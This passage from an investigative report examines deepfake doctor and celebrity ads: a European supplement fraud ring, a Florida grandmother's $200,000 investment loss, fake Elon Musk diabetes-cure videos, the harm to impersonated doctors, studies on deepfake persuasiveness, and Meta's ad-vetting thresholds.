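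Both agencies put the value of the illicit transactions at €240 million or more. Radkova (2026), in *International fraud ring sold supplements as miracle cures*, calls this profit, which it can't be, because the group had to pay for products, advertising, commissions and callers. DIICOT's loss figures, in four currencies, add up to about €185 million at recent exchange rates. None are in Polish zlotys, although police made arrests in Poland, so Polish buyers' losses may be missing. The €240 million may also include money that moved between the group's own companies.

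The Moldovan police statement first gives €240 million as the turnover of the medicine scheme, then gives the same amount for an investment fraud against Romanians between December 2023 and March 2024. The police appear to have confused the two cases. The supplements are the more likely source of the money, because Europol's figure of up to €70 million in 2021 alone doesn't fit a four-month fraud that began two years later.

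The number of buyers is also unclear. The Moldovan statement estimates more than 30,000 victims. BTA's *Romanian Authorities Bust Fake Medicine Network with Warehouse in Bulgaria* gives an average price of €35 per item, and at that price €240 million would buy nearly seven million items. Even if the 30,000 were all in Romania and accounted for only the losses in lei, each would have bought about 60 or 70 items. Some customers ordered repeatedly, but the real number of victims must still be much higher.

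### How much of it was AI?

The Moldovan police say AI created the misleading videos and text, but they are describing the medical and investment ads together. Komersant Ukrainian's *Counterfeit medicines worth hundreds of millions of euros*, citing Europol, lists deepfakes among the group's methods. Neither Eurojust's release nor the DIICOT statement that Tobias quotes mentions AI. No agency has published one of the videos with an analysis of how it was made.

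The Bulgarian part of the case began when Miroslav Nenkov, a doctor and former acting health minister, complained to prosecutors about ads that used his name and image to sell medicines. According to Fakti.bg, he said that AI had created the ads, but officials said they were investigating fraud and the production of the supplements, not the use of AI.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Ads Fuel Massive International Dietary Supplement Scam* states more confidently that the network used AI to make deepfake videos, but it is a machine-generated summary of press coverage, so it adds no independent evidence.

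The group probably used deepfakes in its later years, since two police agencies say so and the tools were cheap. But deepfakes can't explain how it grew. Its best reported year was 2021, when Recorder found affiliates using cloned web pages, one man's photograph under five names and quotations that doctors had never given. Convincing fake video was much harder to make then. Deepfake videos of doctors may have brought in more phone numbers later, but the network already had a way to turn those numbers into sales.

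### Nineteen suspects and no reported trial

BTA reported that six people were detained in Romania and three in Poland, which matches Europol's count of "at least nine" arrests. BTA also lists ten in Moldova, but the Moldovan police say their ten suspects were cooperating and remained free. Authorities seized cash, property and other assets worth at least €17.7 million, about 7 percent of the €240 million. In Romania they blocked 196 websites and took 250,000 boxes and bottles, which would have sold for almost €9 million at the average price.

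The Romanian investigation covers organised crime, fraud, computer fraud, money laundering and tax evasion. Prosecutors may never need to determine whether a doctor's face was synthetic, because none of these offences depends on it. No indictment or trial had been publicly reported by early December 2026, almost seven months after the raids.

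## A doctor's face selling an investment, and a diabetes cure without a doctor

The European supplement sellers usually paired a doctor's face with a supposed medicine. Two entries in Atherton's February analysis each have only one of the two. In Incident 1314 a doctor seemed to recommend an investment, and in Incident 1317 Elon Musk seemed to have a cure for diabetes. Whether they count as "deepfake doctor" cases depends on whether the phrase is about people's trust in doctors or about medical products.

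### How Maurine Meleck lost her savings

Maurine Meleck, 82, lives in Ponte Vedra Beach, Florida, with her grandson Josh, who is 28 and autistic. She has raised him since he was six and had saved about $200,000 for his care after her death. She no longer drives, has no other family nearby and spends much of her time online.

On Facebook she came across what looked like a doctor she admired, someone well known among families affected by autism. Local reports differ on how the contact began. In First Coast News' *'Just heartless'* (2025), she saw a video as she scrolled, while Action News Jax mentions a page that seemed to be the doctor's. In the fullest report, The Citizen's *Elderly Ponte Vedra Beach Woman Spent Decades Protecting Autistic Grandson*, an account in the doctor's name sent her a message. None of the reports describes what she saw as a sponsored ad.

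According to The Citizen, the "doctor" talked with her for months about Josh's needs and her fears for him before bringing up money. Action News Jax reports that he warned her the stock market was about to crash and offered her an investment. The Citizen says he presented cryptocurrency as a safe way to grow her savings. She followed instructions she barely understood, handed over passwords and PINs, and moved money between accounts. She realised what had happened only when she talked to a friend.

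The reports don't make clear how much of the scam AI carried out. The Citizen writes that the doctor appeared in AI-generated video and spoke with her, which could mean live calls with a swapped face or recorded clips with typed messages in between. Landes, in *Florida Grandmother Loses $200K to AI Deepfake Doctor Scam*, says they communicated through Facebook Messenger. If most of the communication was typed, a person probably did much of the persuading, as the callers did for the supplement networks, and the video served mainly to start the conversation.

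The reports also differ on how the money left her accounts. First Coast News says the scammer got into her online banking and emptied her accounts, while Landes says she sent money by email and cheque. Both may have happened. The difference could affect her chances of a refund, because banks are generally more willing to reimburse a thief's withdrawal than a payment the customer sent.

Nobody has published an analysis of the video. Meleck told First Coast News that the face and voice seemed completely real. But she also wrote in her fundraising appeal, *Help autism Grandma who was scammed out of her life savings*, that she is blind in one eye and would probably have missed any flaws, so her account is weak evidence of how good the fake was.

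Landes names the doctor, but the local outlets and Meleck's appeal do not, so the identification is unconfirmed. Landes also dates the police investigation to 11 November 2024, only weeks after the scam supposedly started. Action News Jax says she went to the sheriff's office the month before its report, and according to the AI Incident Database, press coverage began in mid-December 2025. Landes may have the wrong year for the police report.

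The database dates the video to about 1 October 2025, which is probably a year too late. That would leave only two months for the months of conversation, the transfers and the discovery before her fundraising page opened. The Citizen and Landes both put the start in the autumn of 2024, which fits much better.

### What the loss did to her

Meleck told First Coast News that she lost 20 pounds, couldn't sleep and was so angry with herself that she had difficulty functioning. She told Action News Jax that she couldn't eat either. Losing the money harmed her health, but a medicines regulator would have had no product to test.

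The Citizen also reports cuts to Josh's Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment for disabled people with little money, and to her own Social Security, supposedly because the tax authority believed she still had the $200,000. That can't be quite right, because the Social Security Administration runs both programmes and retirement benefits don't depend on savings. She may have emptied a retirement account, which would count as income and could raise the health insurance premiums deducted from her benefit, but the Citizen doesn't say where she kept the money.

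No report mentions any recovered money, and Landes says the police told her the money was gone. News4JAX reported in December 2025 that an investigation was under way, but Action News Jax reported that she was pessimistic about getting anything back. Her appeal has raised $20,550 from 306 donors, about a tenth of the $200,000 she lost.

A scam of this kind can use someone other than a doctor. In another entry in the AI Incident Database, an Ontario retiree, Judy Skene, reportedly lost nearly $1 million after seeing a Facebook ad with an alleged deepfake of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. The scammers later persuaded her to cash in her retirement funds, mortgage her condo and take a cash advance on a credit card.

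Carney, a former central banker, is a plausible person to talk about investments. An autism doctor has no special knowledge of the stock market, but Meleck already trusted this one on the subject that mattered most to her. Her savings were for Josh's care, so advice about them may have seemed to follow naturally from advice about him. By posing as the doctor, the scammer also had something to discuss with her for months before asking for anything, which would hardly have been possible for someone posing as a prime minister.

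### Musk's seventeen hours

In late December 2025 the rapper Boosie Badazz, who has diabetes, wrote on X that he had just seen a video of Elon Musk "saying something about curing diabetes in 17 hours". In the post, quoted in Complex's *Boosie Badazz Asks Elon Musk to Cure His Diabetes*, he asked Musk to have someone contact his assistant. Complex suspected the video was a deepfake but said there was no way to tell.

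Relying on one report from the website opentools.ai, the AI Incident Database describes Boosie as amplifying the video, but the post that Complex quotes only describes it. Neither source identifies the clip, names a product or says that he bought anything.

Similar ads from earlier that year are much better documented. Karissa Bell's *Facebook scammers want you to think Elon Musk can cure diabetes*, published by Engadget in March 2025, reports that scores of Facebook pages had run them since early February. The typical ad opens with a fake Fox News presenter announcing that Musk has found something the drug companies want to hide. It then cuts to real footage of Musk, for example at a political conference or in the Oval Office, with AI-generated speech over it.

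Ahmed (2025), in *Fabricated video shows Elon Musk promoting a diabetes cure*, traced one of the clips to Musk's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast the previous November, where he hadn't mentioned diabetes. Malashenko (2025), in *INAUTHENTIC Ads On Facebook Use FAKE Quotes From Karoline Leavitt*, examined a paid ad in which the White House press secretary seemed to say that Musk had fled the country after threats from Pfizer. Two detection tools rated both voices as probably AI-generated, and Fox News denied producing the video. Musk was in Washington for the president's address to Congress on the evening of 4 March, a day after the ad appeared.

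The ads never reveal the cure. They hint at a fruit, a frozen lemon or "a lemon and a pair of socks", and urge the viewer to click before someone takes the guide down. The link leads to an imitation of a news site such as Fox News or CNN. The page Malashenko reached had a Fox News logo, but its address seemed to belong to a shop for fitness gear. On another fake Fox page, Ahmed found video testimonials that also appeared to be AI-generated.

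A second video on the imitation site can last more than 20 minutes. It ends with a link to a time-limited deal on a supplement, most often Gluco Revive, whose ingredients include juniper berry powder and bitter melon extract. The supplement's own marketing mentions only "blood support" and more energy, so the diabetes claim appears only in the videos. The same was true of the weight-loss claim for the "relaxation drops" that ESET found.

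Many of the long videos use old footage of Barbara O'Neill, an Australian naturopath, and a synthetic version of her voice. Australia permanently banned her from providing health services after she claimed that baking soda could cure cancer. Engadget found no evidence that she was involved in the ads. AAP's *Video of Barbara O'Neill saying lemons cure diabetes is an AI fake* describes a fake interview in which the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper seems to call her "Dr O'Neill", although she isn't a doctor.

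At least one buyer seems to have believed it. An Amazon reviewer of Gluco Revive complained that "Dr. O'Neil" had said to expect a change "in about 17 hours", but a week later nothing had changed. The video Boosie saw also used the 17-hour figure, which is unusual. The ad Malashenko examined promised results in 24 hours, and the fake O'Neill interview promised them in under 72. Boosie's video may well have come from the same sellers or from somebody reusing their script, although nobody has shown this.

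### What the ads cost, and what they put at risk

Atherton's analysis had no ad prices, but Engadget found prices for two ads in Meta's public ad library. One ad cost $300 to $399 and appeared 5,000 to 6,000 times, which works out to $50 to $80 per thousand showings. The other cost $400 to $499 and appeared 10,000 to 15,000 times, which works out to about $27 to $50 per thousand.

Gluco Revive sold on Amazon for $22 to $70. At $50 a bottle, seven sales would cover the cost of a $350 ad, or about one sale for every 800 times the ad appeared. The seller would also have to pay for the bottles, delivery and any commission. A similar product, Gluco Freedom, cost $294 for 180 days' supply, so two orders would more than cover the cost of the ad.

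These two ads may not be typical. Meta normally removes an ad's figures from the library when it takes the ad down, so Engadget could see only the few that remained. Some Amazon listings for Gluco Revive showed thousands of sales in a month, but not how many of the buyers had seen Musk in an ad. Jordan Liles, a reporter at the fact-checking site Snopes, reasonably inferred that sellers who keep advertising a product for weeks or months must be getting results.

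The medical risk is more serious here than with the lipedema cream, because the ads discourage people from using a treatment that works. In Malashenko's example, the fake Musk says that people who take metformin, a standard diabetes drug, are as likely to die as people who eat sweets all day. He claims to have reached a perfect blood sugar reading without metformin or insulin. Science Feedback's *No cure for diabetes currently exists* warns that such products can lead patients to delay or stop their medicine, which is possibly life-threatening. The US Food and Drug Administration has found prescription diabetes drugs hidden in some supposedly natural products, though nobody has reported finding any in Gluco Revive.

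One Amazon reviewer who found the supplement through Facebook said it raised their blood sugar. They tried to return the unused bottles, but the address they were given didn't exist, and the postal service told them hundreds of other returns had been sent there. The review is anonymous and includes no medical record, but it is more specific than anything known about the video in Incident 1317, which has no documented buyer.

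### Musk in place of a doctor

The sellers may have chosen Musk because he suits the ads' story that drug companies are suppressing a cure. A rich outsider is a more natural person to reveal such a cure than a doctor who prescribes the companies' drugs. Engadget suggests that Musk's government post at the time also made him more attractive to fraudsters.

But the same pitch can also work with a doctor. *Altered videos appear to show Wolf Blitzer, Dr. Mehmet Oz promoting diabetes* (O'Rourke, 2023) describes a fake in which a CNN presenter introduces a new diabetes medicine and the video then cuts to Oz, a heart surgeon with a long television career. Sellers also use Musk's face to promote things unrelated to health. AARP's *Criminals Are Using Elon Musk’s Image to Promote Bogus Investments, Fake Products* describes deepfakes of him promoting cryptocurrency schemes. Sellers can evidently combine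 almost any trusted face with almost any product.

### Which entries are "deepfake doctors"?

Incident 1314 belongs under "deepfake doctors" if Meleck's account of the video is right, but not under fake medical endorsements, since nobody was selling her a treatment. Incident 1317 involves a fake cure, but it doesn't belong under "deepfake doctors" because Musk is not a doctor. A version of the ad that led to "Dr O'Neill" would arguably belong there, but there is no record of where Boosie's video led.

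The choice makes a large difference to any total drawn from the five health-related entries in the February batch.

| What is counted | Entries | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything health-related | 1314, 1317, 1338, 1341, 1359 | 5 | About $200,300 |
| A real or invented doctor, selling anything | 1314, 1338, 1341, 1359 | 4 | About $200,300 |
| A health or beauty product, sold by anyone | 1317, 1338, 1341, 1359 | 4 | About $300 |
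| A doctor selling a health or beauty product | 1338, 1341, 1359 | 3 | About $300 |
| A doctor selling a skin cream | 1341 | 1 | About $300 |

Two of these definitions cover four entries each, but the reported losses differ by a factor of more than 600 because one includes Meleck and the other includes Musk. The $300 is Beth Holland's refunded payment for the lipedema cream. It excludes whatever customers spent on the Montenegrin eyedrops.

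Three is the most defensible count for a report on doctors whose names or faces are used to sell health products. A report on how fraudsters exploit trust in doctors should also include Meleck, but it shouldn't present her $200,000 as money spent on fake medicine.

The database's software automatically filed Meleck's case under fraud, with a human as the cause, and the Musk video under false or misleading information, with AI as the cause. A researcher who searched only the fraud category would find the investment and the lipedema cream but miss the diabetes cure, even though the database describes that video as part of an apparent scam.

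## What harm fake medical authority does

Beth Holland got her $300 back, but fake doctor ads can do more serious harm. Buyers can lose their health as well as their money, or give up a treatment that works. The impersonated doctors lose time, money and possibly their patients' trust.

The table shows how strong the evidence is for six kinds of harm. "Measured" would mean someone had counted the harm across a defined group of people, which nobody has done for fake doctor ads as a whole. "Reported" means people have described it happening to them. "Inferred" means it's a reasonable fear without a documented case.

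| Harm | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost money | Reported | Buyers' accounts, and prosecutors' estimates for one European network |
| Unsafe products | Reported, without medical confirmation | Complaints of skin reactions |
| Delayed care | Inferred | Doctors' warnings |
| Abandoned treatment | Reported | A Romanian patient who stopped her blood pressure tablets |
| Damage to the doctor | Reported | The doctors' own accounts |
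| Loss of trust in real doctors | Inferred | Doctors' opinions |

### Lost money

The largest figures in this debate are American totals for every kind of scam. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America gave them to the Senate Special Committee on Aging in July 2026. The FBI received reports of $20.87 billion in losses from Americans in 2025, including more than $7.7 billion lost by people over 60. Most victims don't report, so the Federation estimates the real total at up to $148.2 billion. Winters also said the true cost is 7 to 25 times the reported one. These two statements don't fit together well, because $148.2 billion is only about 7 times the reported total, and 25 times would be more than $500 billion.

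Neither total is very informative about fake doctors. Winters singles out impersonation, investment, tech support and romance scams, and the sale of a useless cream could be counted as impersonation or go unrecorded. People over 60 who reported a loss to the FBI had lost $38,000 on average. About 127 purchases like Holland's would equal one such loss, so fake creams could be very common and still hardly affect the total. Small losses are also likely to go unreported, as in Montenegro.

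The totals are weak evidence about AI as well. Winters told the senators that losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI went on sale, which he dates to the end of 2023. By his figures, reported losses grew by 97 percent from 2019 to 2021, 81 percent from 2021 to 2023 and 67 percent from 2023 to 2025. The dollar increase was largest in the last period, but percentage growth was fastest before these tools were widely available. AI may still have kept losses rising when they would otherwise have levelled off.

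The available figures for fake doctor ads are individual payments like Holland's and the prosecutors' estimates for the European supplement network. Those estimates don't separate sales made with deepfakes from other sales. Maurine Meleck's much larger loss was on an investment.

### Unsafe products

Nobody has published a laboratory test of Svelta Venastra, the bee venom cream or Hally Whitening Lotion, but regulators have found dangerous ingredients in other creams sold online. The US Food and Drug Administration has long warned about skin lighteners containing mercury, which can damage the kidneys and the nervous system. The British medicines regulator has found strong, unlabelled steroids in creams sold as natural remedies for eczema. Steroids calm inflamed skin at first, which can earn a cream good reviews, but prolonged use can thin the skin.

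Those tests did not cover the creams described here. Mercury is a known problem in whitening products sold without the required notification. Hally is one of these products, which makes it worth testing but doesn't show that the lotion contained mercury.

The evidence of actual injury is limited. It includes one anonymous reviewer's reaction to the bee venom cream and the skin problems that Alvin Francisco's followers described after taking imitation capsules. No doctor has publicly confirmed that the product was the cause in either case.

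### Delayed care and abandoned treatment

David Amron feared that his patients would put off proper care because of the lipedema cream, but he didn't describe any who had. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, published in October 2026, finds little direct evidence that false health information from AI has led to delayed treatment, misused medicine, hospital admissions or deaths. Most of the studies it covers assess chatbot answers or people's stated beliefs and intentions.

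The review treats seeing a false claim, believing it, acting on it and suffering harm as separate steps, and warns against taking evidence of one as evidence of the next. It cites a randomised study in which misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. False claims can therefore change what people plan to do about their health, but the study didn't test deepfakes or track whether participants got vaccinated.

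Some patients check with a doctor. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* describes the case of Da-Wen Lu, a glaucoma specialist whose identity sellers have used since at least 2022, first for eye drops and later for supplements. Many patients who believed the ads brought the products to Lu's clinic to ask about them. They had already paid, but Lu could still warn them against relying on a supplement. He would worry more about patients who took the product without coming to see him.

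The evidence of harm from abandoned treatment is stronger, because Mărioara Achim, the Romanian Detonic buyer, became ill after stopping her tablets. But a telephone salesman persuaded her, so her case is an example of fake medical selling in general rather than of a deepfake. The diabetes ads with Elon Musk's face carry a similar risk.

### What it costs the doctor

Maurice Sholas treats children with disabilities in New Orleans. In AARP's podcast episode *Deepfake Doctors*, he describes how a friend sent him a TikTok video and asked, "Is this you?" A man with his face was selling vitamins K2 and D3. The voice wasn't his, but his name was on the lab coat, and he recognised the background from one of his own popular videos.

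Sholas wrote to the account that had posted the video. Whoever ran it kept the video up but added lines to his face and altered his teeth. He believes they did this so they could deny it was him. They later blocked him, and he had to ask other people whether the videos were still there. TikTok banned the account within hours of a local television reporter's inquiry, but by then copies had spread to Instagram and X.

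Sholas's lawyer advised him to pay for a verified Instagram account, which didn't help. "I feel like I had to pay for the privilege of being me," he says. The lawyers then brought in a crisis management specialist, who recommended a public relations firm to find the fakes and push them down with genuine material. The price was $9,000 to $20,000, which Sholas couldn't afford. He now makes more videos of his own and reports each fake that he or someone else notices.

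He also worries about his licence. If a buyer fell ill after taking the vitamins, they might sue him over advice he never gave. He has more to lose than most doctors, because law firms hire him as an expert witness and opposing lawyers question him about his record. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, raised the same danger in Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026), and the association wants guidance on whether malpractice and cyber insurance would help. The bills and lost time are reported, but the legal risk is inferred, because neither man describes an actual lawsuit.

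Karan Rajan, a British surgeon, could respond much more easily. In April 2025 he found a TikTok ad in which he seemed to recommend moringa capsules for high cortisol, a stress hormone. According to EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’*, the seller had altered a podcast interview from early 2023 in which Rajan talked about endometriosis. He asked the company to stop using his likeness, and it blocked him. He then posted a warning to his own followers, 5.3 million of them on TikTok alone. He doesn't mention any expense. He said he was most concerned that people who didn't know him would believe the ad and might buy something "untested, unregulated and dangerous".

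A large following doesn't fully protect a doctor's reputation. Sanjay Gupta, CNN's medical correspondent, said that fakes of him selling products such as an Alzheimer's cure had deceived even some acquaintances. Whyte told Axios that everyone in the profession knows somebody affected, and that embarrassment probably keeps other victims quiet. This is his impression, and nobody has published a survey of how many doctors have been impersonated or how it harmed them.

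### Trust in real doctors

The most speculative question here is whether fake doctors make people trust real ones less. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* proposes that repeated exposure gradually wears down trust in medical institutions. According to the October 2026 review, the causation could also run the other way, with people who already distrust doctors turning to dubious sources. Surveys taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations. Studies that follow the same people over several years could, but they are still missing.

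The Next Web reports that doctors are seeing patients who arrive confused and misinformed. This shows that some people believe false advice, but someone who buys a cream because a doctor appeared to recommend it, if anything, trusts doctors too much. The buyer would more likely lose trust later, after learning the video was fake and starting to doubt the real doctor's videos too.

The medical profession still seems to have trust to lose. In a survey experiment by Landrum et al. (2026), participants rated licensed clinicians as more credible than AI as a source of health advice, although those sceptical of medical authority tended to rate the AI advice more favourably. The experiment tested openly labelled advice, not fakes, but it helps explain why a seller would present an AI figure as a doctor instead of disclosing that it is AI.

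### Can viewers tell?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people can tell real doctors' ads from deepfake ones. The closest evidence comes from hospitals and general tests of deepfakes.

In *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, eye surgery patients watched educational videos presented by AI avatars of surgeons. They generally had trouble telling that the videos were AI-made, though a few noticed something unnatural about one surgeon's avatar. These patients had no reason to suspect a trick, so they are a fairly good stand-in for people scrolling through social media. But the videos gave genuine medical information, so nothing in the script would have made them suspicious.

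People are better at spotting deepfakes when they know to look for them, and people watching an ad usually aren't asked to judge whether the face is real. The University of Florida (2026) reported that participants beat AI detectors at spotting deepfake videos, and that those with stronger analytical thinking and internet skills did best. In *Is this real?*, which appears to be the study behind that report, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second clips of people talking about everyday subjects. The clips came from a research collection released around 2020, and fakes have improved a great deal since.

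Fake voices may be harder to detect. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80 percent of the time and identified AI voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time. This matters for cases like the Philippine lotion ads, where the sellers probably changed only the sound.

People's confidence that they can spot a deepfake is a poor guide to whether they can. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education*, a pilot study, found that people who had seen deepfakes before were 26 percent less likely to think the avatar could pass for a real person. The paper suggests that overconfidence may explain this, since research generally finds that people overestimate their ability to spot fakes. Participants were told that the avatar was artificial, so the study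 didn't test whether they would have noticed on their own.

In a test by the security company iProov, only 0.1 percent of participants judged every item correctly. In the AARP podcast, the fraud specialist Frank McKenna cites the test and says that only 0.1 percent of people can identify deepfakes, so 99.9 percent scroll past them unaware. The figure doesn't support his conclusion, because someone who made a single mistake could still recognise most fakes.

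### Does a doctor's face make people believe or buy?

*Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (Lee and Hameleers, 2025) reports the closest experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 308 American Facebook users to three groups. One group watched a 38-second video in which an invented Dr Sarah Jones of the World Health Organization claimed that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. To make the video, the researchers filmed an assistant and laid a real doctor's face over hers. Another group read the same claim, credited to Dr Jones, in a Facebook post, and the control group saw a post about a meteor shower.

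All participants then rated their agreement with three false or dubious statements about cold water on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.10 after the video, 2.63 after the text and 2.41 in the control group. Group membership explained about 4 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for people's earlier beliefs about cancer, which is a small effect. The difference between video and text was barely statistically significant, and only after the researchers adjusted for those beliefs. The difference between the video and control groups was significant with or without that adjustment.

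The video worked best on people who described themselves as careful. Among those who said they try hard to reach accurate conclusions about health, the estimated score was 3.41 after the video and 2.51 after the text. Among those who cared less, the video made almost no difference. Lee and Hameleers suggest that a video of an expert looks like good evidence to people who want evidence. People who describe themselves as careful may not actually check more than others, but the result gives reason to doubt that only careless viewers fall for these ads.

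The experiment tested what video adds, not what a medical title adds, because both the video and the text named a doctor. Another limit is that the researchers collected the answers in May 2021, when fakes were cruder. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of 22 papers, found only six studies that bear on whether deepfakes mislead people more than other formats. Their results were mixed and showed no clear advantage over text.

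Other studies come closer to testing the effect of the doctor. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which 120 participants found AI-generated health news harder to recognise as misleading when it came from an authoritative source. In *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in Changsha, China, about pictures of doctors aged 25, 40 and 60. The oldest got a median credibility score of 14 out of 15 from both the 294 people who saw AI-generated pictures and the 300 who saw real ones. The youngest got 10 from the first group and 11 from the second.

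In light of that finding, ageing Sholas and Nicole James, the British doctor whose videos somebody copied on Instagram, may have made both fakes more convincing. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* suggests that makers of deepfakes deliberately exploit this bias. But Sholas's own explanation fits his case better, because the wrinkles appeared after he complained.

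An AI doctor can also be less persuasive than a real one. Wang, Wu and Ni (2026), in *The detachment of responsibility*, showed 211 Chinese participants a message about pancreatic cancer screening, delivered by a person or by that person's digital avatar. The speaker appeared as either a doctor or a blogger. People were less willing to follow the advice when the avatar gave it, apparently because they felt that nobody was answerable for it. That feeling was stronger when the avatar was a doctor. This explanation applies only if viewers realise they are watching an avatar, which a seller using a deepfake tries to prevent.

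In *Psychological manipulation mechanisms of false fitness and supplement information*, Huang, Leng and colleagues (2026) showed simulated supplement ads to 630 adults in China. Some ads had a label, with no doctor's face, saying that experts or research institutions had helped improve the product. Participants who relied more on such cues were more willing to buy, with a correlation of 0.76, but they reported both in the same questionnaire, so the correlation doesn't show that the label made them more willing.

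The other study, *Investigating GLP-1 sourcing preferences on social media and motivations for use*, asked people who used or were considering GLP-1 weight-loss drugs to choose between social media posts. Branding and images affected their intention to buy more than the caption did. When asked what had shaped their view of the drugs, 51.7 percent named medical professionals on social media and 52.9 percent named medical professionals they had met in person. If that is typical, a fake doctor on Instagram could influence patients nearly as much as their own doctor does.

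None of these experiments tested a cream or recorded a real purchase. They show that a fake expert can change beliefs slightly and that apparent expertise affects credibility, but nobody can calculate from them how much a deepfake increases sales.

### Old quackery, or something worse?

McKenna, who has worked against fraud for 30 years, thinks health has always been a target and always will be. He says AI "isn't really changing that" and only makes such scams easier for anybody to run. His view is supported by two cases: the European supplement network grew, and the Philippine scar remover reached a large audience, without depending on deepfakes.

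The opposing view is that a known doctor's face creates trust that a white coat can't. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* argues that a familiar face and voice create this trust before the viewer thinks about the claim. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) likewise distinguishes the credibility that comes from seeming familiar from the credibility that comes from looking qualified. A deepfake of a patient's own doctor has both kinds. The experiment with Dr Jones couldn't test the effect of familiarity because her viewers had never seen her before.

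The buyers' explanations support the second view. Holland trusted the lipedema cream because she thought Amron was behind it. After Sholas appeared on local television, a friend's husband told him, "I actually bought that because I thought it was you." The man knew Sholas personally, and a stranger in a lab coat might not have persuaded him. But these are only two buyers, and one of them probably saw genuine footage. People who have been fooled may also prefer an explanation that makes their mistake understandable.

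Both views can be right about different customers. An actor or an invented specialist is probably enough to persuade someone ready to believe in a miracle cream. A familiar face matters more for people who would normally be cautious, and AI has made it easy to fake faces that only a small group would recognise. Sellers once had little reason to imitate a children's rehabilitation doctor like Sholas. He thinks they chose him because they were marketing the vitamins to Black Americans, who might be readier to trust a Black doctor.

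## How platforms and the law deal with fake doctor ads

Ordinary Facebook posts go up at once, but Meta checks ads before showing them. It therefore has a chance to stop a fake doctor ad before anyone sees it, and it earns money from the ads it runs. Much of the legal argument in Europe and the United States is about how far this makes Meta responsible.

### How an ad gets onto Facebook, and back onto it

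To buy an ad from Meta, a seller needs a user account, a page for the ad to appear under and a way to pay. The seller uploads the video with a link, sets a budget and describes the audience, perhaps women over 40 in the United States. Software checks the ad against Meta's rules, and employees review some doubtful ads. An approved ad competes in an automated auction for space on people's screens. Meta considers both the bid and its estimate of how likely each person is to respond, so the highest bid doesn't always win.

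Once some people click on an ad for a lipedema cream, Meta's software can show it to others like them, so the seller doesn't have to find the patients. According to internal Meta documents obtained by the news agency Reuters, people who click on scam ads are also likely to see more of them. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the agency's articles, which describe in detail how fraudulent advertisers get past the checks.

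Opening a user account takes little more than a name and a birthdate. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its advertising business in China, found that fake and stolen accounts were widespread. Advertisers could also buy software that made fraudulent ads look innocuous and use AI to forge documents in case Meta asked who they were.

If Meta discovers a fraud, it can take down the ad and disable the account behind it. But the seller still has the video, the website and the stock, and needs only another account to advertise again. Jeff Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tested how hard it is to get one. Resellers set up accounts for him for $30 or less each, even though he told them he wanted to run banned ads. His ads, which offered a return of 10 percent a week, ran for a week in November 2025 and reached more than 20,000 people.

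Some rented accounts come from large Chinese agencies whose ads Meta treated more leniently. When its software flagged one of these ads, the ad stayed up until an employee reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025, Meta's staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million worth of rule-breaking ads in a month. They proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of that, and expected the advertisers to move to other accounts. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that these numbers weren't final and that the company had removed many dozens of accounts. He also said its systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before users saw them.

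Rented accounts could explain why new copies of the lipedema ad kept appearing during the eleven days when David Amron's clinic was reporting them, but nobody has shown where those sellers got their accounts.

### The 95 percent threshold

Incident 1268, which Atherton cited for the link between fraud and ad targeting, concerns the first Reuters article, published on 6 November 2025. In late 2024, Meta estimated that ads for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products, would bring in 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. It estimated that scam ads with clear signs of fraud brought in about $7 billion a year, and it was showing users about 15 billion of these ads a day.

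Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win ad auctions. If the software correctly rated 100 advertisers as 90 percent likely to be frauds, banning them all would remove 90 frauds and ten honest businesses. Under Meta's policy, all 100 could keep advertising at a higher price.

Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that Meta increases its profit margin through this surcharge on suspicious advertisers. Stone said the aim was to make those advertisers less competitive, and that tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If the tests were right, the surcharge cost Meta a little money, but bans would probably have cost it more. A February 2025 document barred the team vetting advertisers from taking any action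 that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of revenue, about $135 million in half a year. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

Stone also said the documents gave "a selective view", and that the 10.1 percent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months, and Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The number of removals isn't comparable to the 15 billion showings a day, because Meta can show one ad thousands of times. The fall in reports is better evidence of progress, unless users had given up on reporting. In 2023, Meta staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

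The $7 billion and the 15 billion daily showings imply an average price of about $1.28 per thousand showings, while Engadget's two Musk diabetes ads cost between $27 and $80. That may have been a normal price for their audience. Winters cites an estimate that Meta earned $14.3 million from leading Medicare scammers, whose ads appeared 215 million times in a year, which is about $67 per thousand if both numbers cover the same period. Nearly three quarters of those showings went to people aged 65 or over. Older Americans are apparently expensive to reach, while the average includes much cheaper countries. One $50 sale pays for about 750 showings at $67 per thousand and about 39,000 at $1.28, so an ad in a cheap market can be profitable even if hardly anyone believes it.

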